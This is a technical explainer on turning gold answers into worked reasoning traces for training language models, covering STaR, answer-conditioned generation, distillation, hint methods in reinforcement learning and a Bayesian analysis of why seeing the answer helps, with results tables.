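# Turning gold answers into worked solutions for training language models

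## From a final answer to a worked solution: the basic ideas

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far, and uses those probabilities to choose one. On problems that take several steps, such models tend to do much better if they write out the steps before answering, and researchers have been training them to do so since at least 2017. This training needs examples of written steps, but most datasets contain only questions and their *gold answers*, the final answers recorded as correct. One remedy is to show a language model the question and the gold answer, ask it for the steps in between, and train a model on what it writes.

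Suppose 3 pens cost £2. How much do 12 pens cost? The gold answer is 8. A person can easily write out the steps between the question and the answer: 12 pens make 4 groups of 3, each group costs £2, and 4 × 2 = 8. Those written steps are a *trace*. Older papers call this a rationale, an explanation or a chain of thought. A few datasets also include a *reference solution*, which is a full solution, usually from a human expert.

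### Plenty of answers, few solutions

School mathematics shows the imbalance. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) surveyed the existing collections in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The largest public one had 210,000 Chinese primary-school problems but no solutions in ordinary language. Another had 18,000 problems with only equations or final answers. Their own dataset, GSM8K, is smaller, at 8,500 problems, because they paid people to write each problem and explain its solution.

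Writing worked solutions by hand is still laborious. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), on inferring formulas from pictures of physical fields, has curated reasoning for only 1,500 of its 15,000 instances. For each trace, someone had to extract the visual cues, check them against the known solution and write a coherent derivation. The researchers also had models imitate the curated traces for further instances, but the results contained invented cues and logical gaps that were hard to filter out.

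Bare answers don't show a model how to reach them. The record "3 for £2, what do 12 cost? 8" leaves out the division and multiplication, and its answer fits 12 − 4 as well as 4 × 2. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of GSM8K test problems when trained to write a solution first and 5.2% when trained to give the answer directly.

Training on bare answers can still help, and whether traces work better depends a good deal on the benchmark. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on answers alone to MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Its score on MuSiQue rose from 34.2% to 56.2%, but its score on a similar benchmark that it had not trained on fell from 51.6% to 47.9%. Training on the model's own correct traces instead produced a smaller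 gain on MuSiQue, to 42.6%, but slightly raised the score on the other benchmark, to 52.1%.

### Fine-tuning, teachers and students

*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training in which an existing model learns to reproduce given texts token by token. Each example has a prompt $x$ and a target text $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

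$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Training with this formula raises the probability the model gives to the next token in the target, at every position. The formula doesn't test whether a step is valid, so the model learns bad steps the same way it learns good ones. It also weights every token equally, and the answer is a tiny fraction of the tokens in a long trace, so Li and colleagues add a separate term for the answer tokens.

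*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, on the outputs or token probabilities of another, the *teacher*. *EKLAV* (2026) describes the standard version, in which each example contains a task input, the teacher's trace and the final answer, and the student learns to reproduce both the trace and the answer. In the version that uses probabilities, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to all possible next tokens. After "12 ÷ 3 =", for example, the teacher might put 97% on "4" and spread the rest over other tokens, and the student adjusts its own probabilities towards these. The teacher in this version may only score text, without writing any, so "teacher" here means any model that writes or scores traces. Teacher and student can also be the same model at different stages.

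A trace is *in-distribution* for a student if the student already gives it a fairly high probability before training. The same trace can be in-distribution for one student and not for another, and being in-distribution doesn't make a trace correct. For example, "12/3 × 2 = 8" and a chatty paragraph about bundles of pens are equally valid, but a student may give one a much higher probability than the other.

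### Where traces come from

People can write them. This gives the most control over quality, and Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, judged it too expensive to repeat for every interesting problem. (Hand-built templates can stand in for people where a general method is already known. Long addition is such a case, and it is among the tasks on which Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad".)

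A model can write worked solutions from the question alone, which is called *forward generation*. An *answer-match filter* then keeps the solutions whose final answer equals the gold answer. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, with GPT-3.5 as the teacher. They sampled solutions to each question until one had the right answer or ten tries had failed, and continued until they had 20,000 examples per dataset.

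How much survives the filter depends on *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If the teacher gets a question right half the time, ten tries produce at least one usable trace 99.9% of the time. If it gets the question right once in a hundred tries, the chance drops below 10%. Forward generation therefore produces a training set with few traces for the questions that the teacher usually gets wrong.

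*Answer-conditioned generation* gets around this by including the gold answer in the teacher's prompt. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) compares this method with forward generation, keeping everything else equal. The forward prompt gives only the problem and asks the teacher to derive the answer, while the answer-conditioned prompt adds the gold answer and asks for reasoning that arrives at it. If $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $c$ the trace, forward generation samples from $P(c \mid q)$ and answer-conditioned generation samples from $P(c \mid q, a)$, although a student facing a new question has only $q$.

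Switching from forward to answer-conditioned generation can take only a small change to the prompt. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better*, put seven solved examples before each question. For forward generation, each example gives the question, then the explanation, then the answer. For answer-conditioned generation, the answer comes before the explanation, and the prompt includes the new question's gold answer, so the model writes only the explanation. They did not filter the explanations this second prompt produced. They also tried a hybrid that uses the forward explanation where its answer is right and otherwise falls back on the answer-conditioned one, much as STaR does for questions the model has failed.

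Lastly, a model can expand a reference solution. If an expert wrote only "12/3 × 2 = 8", the model explains that 12/3 is the number of groups and 2 is the price of each. Strictly, this is answer-conditioned generation in which the model sees more than the answer. The reference solution fixes the method as well as the result, whereas a model given only the 8 can use any method to reach it.

### What the student trains on

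The teacher's prompt and the student's prompt are not the same. Here is the pens question at both stages, with answer-only training for comparison.

| Stage | Prompt | Text that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the trace | Pens cost 3 for £2. What do 12 cost? The correct answer is 8. Write the steps that lead to it. | 12 pens make 4 groups of 3. Each group costs £2. 4 × 2 = 8. Answer: 8 |
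| Student trains on the trace | Pens cost 3 for £2. What do 12 cost? | 12 pens make 4 groups of 3. Each group costs £2. 4 × 2 = 8. Answer: 8 |
| Student trains on the answer only | Pens cost 3 for £2. What do 12 cost? | 8 |

Zhu and colleagues express this formally as turning a dataset of question-answer pairs $(x, y)$ into a dataset of $(x, (r, y))$, where $r$ is the trace. The gold answer stays at the end of the target text but must be removed from the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues delete this hint before training, so that each example reads as though the model had found the solution unaided. A student trained with the hint in place could do well by copying it, but new questions come without a hint.

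Deleting the hint does not remove its influence on the trace. A teacher shown the 8 might write "3 × 2 = 6, add 2, so 8". The arithmetic is correct and the final answer matches, so an answer-match filter cannot tell this trace from the sound one in the table. Yet the 12 never enters the calculation, and the same steps would give £8 for 15 pens, or 300. A trace like this, which reaches a known answer without validly deriving it, is a *rationalisation*. This narrow sense is the one that matters for judging quality, but Zelikman and colleagues use the word neutrally for every trace that a model writes with the answer given, including the sound one.

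Errors in the dataset make things worse. If the dataset wrongly gave the answer as 9, a compliant model could write 12 − 3 = 9 and pass the same filter. Something similar happened when *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) replaced gold answers with randomly chosen wrong ones. On a multiple-choice question whose true answer was C, a teacher given A as the answer wrote that A was correct, gave reasons, and ruled out the other three options.

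### Human-written rationales before 2022

The idea of training on written reasoning predates the models that can now produce it. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with human-written rationales. About 34,000 came from practice material for exams such as the GMAT and GRE, and crowdworkers (people doing small paid tasks online) wrote the other 70,000 by varying those. The researchers trained a system to generate a small program that prints the rationale as it runs and then picks one of five options. It scored 36.4%, while standard neural networks scored between 20.2% and 20.8%, about the same as guessing.

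That gap mostly measures the benefit of being able to do arithmetic inside the program, since the standard networks also trained on the rationales. The evidence for the rationales themselves is the paper's report that its method fails without them, because too many programs could lead from a question to its answer and the written steps narrow the search. The problems the method solved mostly took one or two operations. Cobbe and colleagues later faulted the dataset for repetitive problems and poor quality control of the solutions, and noted inconsistencies in around 30% of a subset that other researchers had already cleaned up.

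Work on explanations outside mathematics was less encouraging. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to a corpus of some 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One explanation reads: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." A network trained only to predict labels scored 84.01%, and one also trained to produce explanations scored 83.96%. When the explanation came first and the label was predicted from it, accuracy dropped to about 82%, although many more of the explanations were correct.

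Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, did the same for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Adding the human explanations during training raised the accuracy of a BERT classifier (an early pretrained language model) by 1.7 points, from 63.8% to 65.5%, on 950 questions. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that scores on a set of that size are uncertain by about 3 points either way. With a stronger model, T5, they got 68.84% without explanations, and 69.26% and 68.95% with two ways of training on them. None of the differences was statistically significant. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) reports no improvement on three further tests, including e-SNLI, from retrieving past explanations and giving them to the model as input.

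There are at least two possible reasons. One, which Li, Chen and colleagues mention, is that crowdworkers' explanations are often illogical or ungrammatical. Another is that the explanations often reveal the answer, and a model may learn to rely on that at the expense of everything else. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the explanations for CommonsenseQA and 97% of those in e-SNLI do this. In both projects, the annotators saw the correct answer first and then explained why it was right, so this was answer-conditioned generation with humans as the teachers.

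Poorly written explanations seem to be at least part of the problem. In 2022, Li, Chen and colleagues took the two training set-ups that had gained nothing from crowdworkers' explanations, kept T5 as the student, and used explanations from GPT-3 instead. Accuracy rose on all three of their datasets, but by less than three points on each.

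## Showing the model the answer to questions it failed

Using GPT-3 as a teacher makes sense only if it is better than the student. Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) in 2022, in which the same model writes the traces and then trains on them. The method needs a large set of questions with gold answers and about ten worked examples. When the model gets a question wrong, STaR gives it the gold answer and has it try again.

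### One round of STaR

The researchers used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Each round goes like this:

1. GPT-J attempts every training question once. The prompt begins with the worked examples, which lead the model to write a trace before its answer.
2. The traces go through an answer-match filter.
3. For each question it got wrong, GPT-J tries again with the gold answer in the prompt as a hint. On multiple-choice questions, the hint is the word "CORRECT" beside the right option, and the worked examples carry the same mark.
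4. The same filter checks these second tries, because GPT-J sometimes picks another option even when the right one is marked.
5. The researchers delete the hint from the prompts and fine-tune the original GPT-J on all the traces that passed.

The newly trained model then attempts all the questions again, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops improving.

On the question about 12 pens at 3 for £2, the model might first write "12 × 2 = 24". The filter rejects this, and the model tries again after being shown the answer, 8. If it now writes that 12 pens make 4 groups at £2 each, that trace goes into the training set.

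In symbols, let $M_0$ be the original model and $M_{n-1}$ the model from the previous round. For a question $x_i$ with gold answer $y_i$, $M_{n-1}$ writes a trace $r_i$ and an answer $\hat y_i$ without the hint, and a trace $r'_i$ and an answer $\hat y'_i$ with it. Round $n$ then consists of

$$\mathcal{D}_n = \{(x_i, r_i, y_i) : \hat y_i = y_i\}$$

$$\mathcal{H}_n = \{(x_i, r'_i, y_i) : \hat y_i \neq y_i \text{ and } \hat y'_i = y_i\}$$

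$$M_n = \text{train}(M_0,\ \mathcal{D}_n \cup \mathcal{H}_n)$$

The last line trains $M_0$, although $M_{n-1}$ wrote the traces. Zelikman and colleagues restart from the original model each round to avoid overfitting, which can happen when a model trains repeatedly on its own text. Each round therefore influences the next only through the traces. The first round trains for 40 steps and each later round for 20% more than the one before, so the thirtieth round takes 7,912 steps.

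### Why the loop stalls without the second try

Without the second try, the model trains only on questions that it already answers correctly. Zelikman and colleagues show that the method roughly follows a gradient (the direction in which training changes the parameters) of this form:

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\ \nabla \log p(\hat y_i, r_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a wrong answer makes its whole term zero. The model learns nothing from that question, and will get it right in a later round only if training on other questions happens to help. This works for a while, but eventually training on the solved questions no longer helps the model solve new ones. Each round then trains on much the same questions as the one before, and progress stops.

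When GPT-J was trained on addition without hints, it generally did badly on sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. With hints, it could learn several lengths at once, because it had usable traces for long sums from the start.

Each hinted trace may also change the model more than an unhinted one. GPT-J was already confident about the answers it got right without a hint, so training on the traces that led to them changes it relatively little. Zelikman and colleagues expect a stronger signal from hinted traces, at least in the first round, but say the effect is hard to measure.

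As an alternative to showing the answer, Zelikman and colleagues let the model try each failed question more times, with more randomness in its choice of tokens. The resulting models were consistently worse than those trained with neither hints nor extra attempts. The extra attempts produced more right answers with wrong steps. On addition, the model learned to write meaningless intermediate working and stopped improving. Sampling ten attempts also takes about ten times as long as sampling one.

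### What the hint added on three tasks

The addition task used sums of one to five digits. The working followed a rigid format, with one line for each pair of digits showing the answer so far and the carry. Given only the worked examples, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of training with hints raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, its accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without working. This comparison measures the benefit of the whole method, of which the hint is only one part. When the researchers later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many sums of 9 and 10 digits, which it had never seen, although training became less stable.

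The other two tasks allow a direct comparison with and without the hint. All figures in this table are percentages.

| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with worked examples only, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Accuracy after training on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| Accuracy after STaR without the hint | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| Accuracy after STaR with the hint | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| Share of training questions with an unaided trace (STaR with the hint) | 78.2 | 28.2 |
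| Share of training questions with a hinted trace (STaR with the hint) | 8.5 | 0.5 |

On CommonsenseQA, the hint raised GPT-J's accuracy by 3.7 points, or about 45 of the 1,221 test questions. This brought it close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model that was 30 times larger and had trained on answers alone. Training with the hint also helped GPT-J solve more questions unaided. It produced traces without the hint for 78.2% of the training questions, compared with 69.7% when the hint was never used. Part of that difference could be memorization, since the model may have trained on the same questions and their answers in an earlier round, but memorization cannot explain the gain on the test questions.

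The size of this gain depends on whether the worked examples stay in the prompt during fine-tuning, as they did in the runs behind the table's scores. In runs that left them out, the hint raised accuracy by nine points, from 60.9% to 69.9%. Zelikman and colleagues also report the best result of each run, which probably makes every STaR score slightly too high.

Twenty crowdworkers also ranked explanations for CommonsenseQA answers. They were 74% more likely to prefer explanations from a STaR model, in this case one trained without hints, to those written by people. The human explanations were a weak baseline, though. One, "Rivers flow trough valleys", appears more than 400 times in one version of that dataset.

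On GSM8K the hint added only 0.6 points, which is about 8 of 1,319 test problems, and even that gain may come from the ten extra rounds of training in the run with hints. Both scores are far below the 20.6% that Cobbe and colleagues got by training a model of the same size on human-written solutions. These figures are now dated, since *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) started from a model with 4 billion parameters that could already solve about 95% of a much harder set of competition problems.

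### Why it worked on one task and hardly on another

The hint can only help if the model can write an acceptable trace once it knows the answer. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J failed 21.8% of the training questions without the hint, and with it produced a usable trace for about two in five of these. On GSM8K, it failed 71.8% without the hint, and with it produced a usable trace for fewer than one in a hundred of these. The hint therefore yielded only about 37 traces from a training set of 7,473 problems, too few to make much difference.

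Zelikman and colleagues don't explain this gap, but it may come from differences between the tasks. In the addition task, the answer contains the digits that the working has to produce line by line, so the model only has to find the carries. CommonsenseQA traces are short and mostly follow a template. Asked how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog, with "bark" marked as correct, GPT-J wrote that the answer must be a way for dogs to communicate, that dogs bark to communicate, and that the answer is therefore "bark". The correct option provides most of the content of such a trace, and the researchers concede that these traces look more like template-matching than reasoning.

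The answer to a word problem gives much less help in finding the solution. In one of the worked examples for GSM8K, someone works five ten-hour days at $18 an hour, with time and a half after eight hours, and the problem is to find their total pay. A model given the answer, $990, still has to work out the steps, starting with separating normal hours from overtime, and GPT-J was mostly too weak to do so. Since the filter checks only the final answer, GPT-J must nearly always have ended on a different number, even though it had been given the right one.

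Models can also be too weak for the method. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, failed to get started even on addition. Another problem is that some tasks can be too easy to guess. A random choice is right 20% of the time with five options and half the time on yes/no questions, so many poor traces pass the filter.

### Hints for every question or only for failures

STaR uses the hint as a fallback, but one could also give the teacher the answer to every question. Li, Chen and colleagues compared these options in 2022 experiments with GPT-3 as the teacher. Their COTE method generates explanations without the answer and keeps only those that reach the correct one. RP generates explanations with the answer given and keeps them all. CROP combines the two, using RP only for questions that COTE leaves without an explanation.

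The student, T5-base, trained on two tasks at the same time. One was to answer the question directly, and the other was to produce the explanation. The quantity that training reduces is a weighted sum of the losses on the two tasks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

The researchers tried three forms of the second task: the explanation alone, the answer followed by the explanation, and the explanation followed by the answer. They used CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA (yes/no questions that take several inference steps) and OpenbookQA (multiple-choice science questions). The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, with the score for answer-only training in brackets after each dataset's name.

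| Dataset | Second task | COTE | RP | CROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (63.05) | Explanation alone | 63.78 | 63.78 | 64.05 |
| | Answer, then explanation | 64.05 | 64.14 | 64.50 |
| | Explanation, then answer | 63.88 | 63.69 | 63.75 |
| StrategyQA (58.60) | Explanation alone | 60.26 | 60.52 | 60.26 |
| | Answer, then explanation | 60.52 | 60.79 | 60.61 |
| | Explanation, then answer | 60.26 | 60.79 | 61.05 |
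| OpenbookQA (58.08) | Explanation alone | 59.48 | 60.44 | 59.04 |
| | Answer, then explanation | 58.68 | 59.52 | 60.40 |
| | Explanation, then answer | 60.68 | 60.64 | 59.64 |

All 27 scores from training with explanations are higher than those from answer-only training, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. The source of the explanations makes almost no difference. Averaged over the nine rows, COTE scores 61.3, RP 61.6 and CROP 61.5, compared with 59.9 for answers alone. Li and colleagues favour CROP because it has the highest score on two of the three datasets, but it has the lowest score in two of the three OpenbookQA rows. Repeated runs of the same set-up also often differ by more than the sources do.

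Some of the gain over answer-only training may come from the choice of $\alpha$. The researchers picked the best of nine values for each set-up, and for CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA they picked it using the same questions they used for the results in the table. Answer-only training has no such setting to adjust. This can't explain all of the gain, because the gains on OpenbookQA are about as large and come from a separate test set.

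Two things help explain why the three sources gave such similar results. First, many of the explanations were the same. With forward generation, GPT-3 answered about 74% of the CommonsenseQA test questions correctly, so COTE and CROP probably shared around three-quarters of their training explanations. Second, a question without an explanation was still used for the answering task, whereas STaR drops a question if it has no trace. Forward generation therefore hurt the student much less here than it would in STaR.

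The experiment is weak evidence about students that are supposed to reason their way to an answer, because T5 answered directly at test time, without writing an explanation first. The explanations could help only by changing the model's parameters during training, and one that merely justified the answer might help as much as one that derived it. The choice of tasks weakens the evidence further, since writing steps didn't help even GPT-3 on two of them. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3 scored 80.6% when it answered directly and 73.7% when it reasoned first, and the gap was wider on OpenbookQA.

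The explanations were more useful when training questions were scarce. With 100 questions, they raised accuracy from 27.1% to 33.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 28.3% to 32.9% on OpenbookQA. Larger students benefited only slightly. T5-3B, with 3 billion parameters, went from 81.8% to 82.5% on CommonsenseQA. Li and colleagues point out that this is about ten points higher than STaR, which used GPT-J, a model twice the size. Nearly all of that lead comes from the choice of student, since T5-3B reached 81.8% when trained on answers alone.

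### The hint step since 2023

Some later work dropped the hint. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) kept STaR's filter and its return to the original model, but sampled many solutions to each question instead of giving the model a second try with the hint. In preliminary experiments, for which the paper gives no figures, the hint led to many more solutions with the right answer and wrong reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had objected to extra sampling for the same reason. Singh and colleagues were using PaLM 2, though, which is a much stronger model than GPT-J and may have been better at finding sound solutions by repeated sampling.

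In 2025 and 2026, researchers returned to giving models the answer as a hint on questions that repeated sampling fails to solve, usually with extra checks or in a weaker form. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) have the teacher attempt each competition problem 30 times and show it the answer only if fewer than half of the attempts succeed. For problems with at most one success, they also insert the answer partway through a failed attempt. They then filter out the most suspicious fifth of the traces written with the answer in view, which leaves 3,652 of these alongside 5,777 unaided traces in the final training set.

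Other researchers have used hints in reinforcement learning, where the same stall occurs as in STaR. In the usual method, the model makes a group of attempts at a question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing. *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) handles this much as STaR does, by having the model explain the gold answer and training it on the explanation. Chen and colleagues turn the answer into a general hint about the knowledge required, and add it to the question only when all attempts have failed. With a small Llama model, this raised accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems from 56.9% to 58.0%, while giving the hint with every question lowered it to 53.1%. Putting the answer itself in the prompt did more harm than less direct hints. Their method keeps the hint in the prompt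 during training, whereas STaR deletes it, and the model learned to copy the answer.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guards against this by rejecting any hint that gives away the answer or a key calculation. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding part of a reasoning trace to hard questions and revealing less of it as the model improves. STaR's original second try is now also a baseline for newer methods. For example, *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) tests it on competition problems that the model had failed 32 times.

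## Why seeing the answer makes a solution easier to write

Every use of hints so far assumes that a model can often explain an answer it could not find. *RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares this to human learning, where working out why an answer is right takes less searching than finding it. A learner who knows the answer can notice a mistake and keep going, stop once the solution is complete, or work backwards from the answer to what it depends on.

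To test whether this holds for language models, they took 50 questions from CrossThink-QA, a dataset that covers science, economics and other subjects. Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, had failed each question eight times. They then gave the model the answers and asked for the reasoning. For more than half of the questions, GPT-5 judged the reasoning correct and found no sign that the model had known the answer.

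In one example, the model had to name the renewable energy source with the highest capacity factor (the share of its maximum output that a plant actually produces). Without the answer, it estimated 80–90% for hydroelectric plants and 50–60% for geothermal plants, and wrongly chose hydroelectric. When shown the answer, it estimated 40–60% for hydroelectric and 60–70% or more for geothermal. Lin and colleagues consider the new estimates more accurate. However, the model's preliminary reasoning begins by noting that the answer is geothermal, so it may have picked numbers to fit. Probability theory explains why seeing the answer helps a model find good traces and helps it just as much to find traces that merely fit the answer.

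### The trace as a hidden variable

Many traces $r$ could lead from a question $x$ to the same answer $y$, and the dataset contains none of them, so the trace is a *hidden* (or latent) variable. The probability that the model answers question $x$ with $y$ is a sum over all possible traces, which is also how Zelikman and colleagues described the model in STaR:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

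Here $p(r \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes the trace from the question alone, known as the *prior*. The other factor, $p(y \mid x, r)$, is the probability that it gives the answer $y$ after writing that trace. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, which is the probability of each trace once the answer is known:

$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)} \propto p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

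Knowing the answer therefore multiplies the probability of each trace $r$ by $p(y \mid x, r) / p(y \mid x)$. A trace becomes more likely if it leads to the answer more often than the model's traces do on average, and less likely otherwise.

Suppose that a weak model writes only four kinds of trace for the earlier question about 12 pens at 3 for £2. The probabilities here are invented.

| Kind of trace | Example | Probability before seeing the answer | Chance of leading to 8 | Probability after seeing the answer |
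|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 12 pens make 4 groups of 3, at £2 a group | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Vague | Use the offer to find the price of 12 pens | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Specious | Multiply 3 by 2, then add 2 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| Wrong | Multiply 12 by £2 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

The model's overall chance of answering 8 is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.9 + 0 = 0.052. Conditioning on the answer raises the valid trace's probability to 0.018/0.052, or about 0.35, which is 17 times its original value. The wrong trace's probability falls to zero. The specious trace also becomes 17 times more likely because it predicts the answer just as well as the valid one, so the valid trace remains twice as likely as the specious one. Conditioning changes a trace's probability according to how well it predicts the answer, so validity matters only to the extent that it improves that prediction.

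Forward generation with an answer-match filter would give the same mixture of traces, because the filter keeps each trace as often as it leads to the gold answer, which is the reweighting in Bayes' rule. But it would take about 19 attempts to get one usable trace, while a model that could sample directly from the posterior would need no filter. In this idealized case, seeing the answer saves attempts but does not produce better traces than filtering.

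Saving attempts matters most for hard questions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* that training on filtered samples pulls the student towards the posterior in proportion to the model's accuracy on each question. A question the model gets right 50% of the time counts ten times as much as one it gets right 5% of the time. They find a similar bias towards easy questions in reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards.

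### When conditioning on the answer helps

Lin and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They define the *utility* of a trace as its chance of leading to the gold answer, $s(r) = p(y \mid x, r)$. Its average over traces written from the question alone is $\mu = p(y \mid x)$. Its average over the posterior is

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim p(r \mid x, y)}[s(r)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{r \sim p(r \mid x)}[s(r)^2]}{\mu} = \mu + \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\mu} \geq \mu$$

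The first step substitutes Bayes' rule. The second uses the fact that the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Since a variance is never negative, conditioning on the answer never lowers the average utility. In the pens example, it raises the average from 0.052 to 0.49. The gain depends on how much the traces differ in their chance of leading to the answer. If they all had the same chance, seeing the answer would change nothing. The theorem requires $\mu$ to be above zero, so at least one trace must have some chance of reaching the answer.

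Utility in this sense measures only how well a trace predicts the answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness*, wanted traces that are also short, and worked out when the theorem extends to other goals. For any score $S(r)$, their proof gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim p(r \mid x, y)}[S(r)] - \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p(r \mid x)}[S(r)] = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, S)}{\mu}$$

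The covariance is over traces written from the question alone. Conditioning on the answer raises the average score if traces that lead to the answer also tend to score well, and lowers it if they tend to score badly. Lin and colleagues did not need to state this condition because their score is $s$ itself, so the covariance is the variance of $s$, which can't be negative.

Chen and colleagues multiply $s$ by a factor that shrinks as the trace gets longer, and the condition fails if this penalty is too harsh. Suppose a model writes two traces equally often. The short one leads to the answer 20% of the time and has no penalty, so it scores 0.2. The long one leads to the answer 80% of the time, but the penalty divides its score by ten, to 0.08. Conditioning on the answer lowers the average score from 0.14 to 0.104, because the posterior gives more weight to the long trace. In their experiments,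 a harsher penalty on a model with 1.5 billion parameters halved its accuracy on the 2024 AIME (a competition with 30 problems a year), from 26.7% to 13.3%, and shortened its traces by only 8%. The drop in accuracy amounts to four problems, so it only weakly supports the theory.

The same formula applies to validity. Let $S$ be 1 for a valid trace and 0 for any other. In the pens example the covariance is positive, so conditioning on the answer raises the share of valid traces from 2% to 35%. If the dataset wrongly gave the answer as 9, valid traces would hardly ever lead to it, so the covariance would be negative and showing the model the answer would make valid traces rarer.

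### A lower bound that links teacher and student

The student will not see the answer, so training has to make good traces more likely under the prior. RAVR and Variational Reasoning both do this by *variational inference*, a standard method for models with hidden variables. Let $q(r \mid x, y)$ be the distribution of traces from a teacher that sees the answer, and let $p$ describe the student. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum over traces by $q$ gives

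$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \sum_r q(r \mid x, y)\, \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{q(r \mid x, y)}$$

This is the logarithm of an average over the teacher's traces. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log p(y \mid x) \geq \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}[\log p(y \mid x, r)] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(r \mid x, y)\,\|\,p(r \mid x)\big)$$

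The first term on the right is high when the teacher's traces lead the student to the gold answer. The second is a *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the teacher and student write the same traces with the same probabilities, and it grows as the teacher gives more probability to traces that the student would rarely write. Training can raise the right-hand side by making the teacher more likely to write traces that reach the answer in ways the student might have found, or by making the student more likely to write the teacher's traces.

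The two sides differ by the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, so the best teacher samples from the posterior. In the pens example, such a teacher would reach the left-hand side's value of log 0.052 = −2.96. A teacher that always wrote the valid trace would score log 0.9 + log 0.02 = −4.02, and one that always wrote the specious trace would score −4.71. The valid trace scores higher only because the student was already twice as likely to write it, so the specious trace would have scored higher if it had been the more common one.

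### RAVR

In RAVR, the teacher and the student are the same model with different prompts. The teacher's prompt includes the answer and instructions to write a first-person monologue that reads as though the model were solving the problem for the first time, including any backtracking. Without these style instructions, training often became unstable.

The teacher's reward for a trace depends on how much better the trace predicts the answer than the student's own traces do:

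$$R(r) = \max\big(0,\ \log p(y \mid x, r) - \mathbb{E}_{r' \sim p(r' \mid x)}[\log p(y \mid x, r')]\big)$$

Lin and colleagues multiply the KL term by this reward, so a trace no better than the student's average has no effect on the student. They also continue to train the model on traces it writes from the question alone.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B on CrossThink-QA and, separately, on 5,000 problems from the DeepMath mathematics dataset. The comparisons include GRPO, the usual group-based reinforcement learning method, and DAPO, a refinement of it. The table gives percent accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the average over six benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, one other general test and four in mathematics).

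| Method | GPQA-Diamond, trained on CrossThink-QA | Six-benchmark average, trained on CrossThink-QA | GPQA-Diamond, trained on DeepMath | Six-benchmark average, trained on DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.5 | 37.2 | 21.5 | 37.2 |
| GRPO | 35.0 | 43.5 | 33.2 | 43.3 |
| DAPO | 35.4 | 42.4 | 34.8 | 44.3 |
| RAVR | 40.9 | 44.8 | 34.6 | 45.0 |

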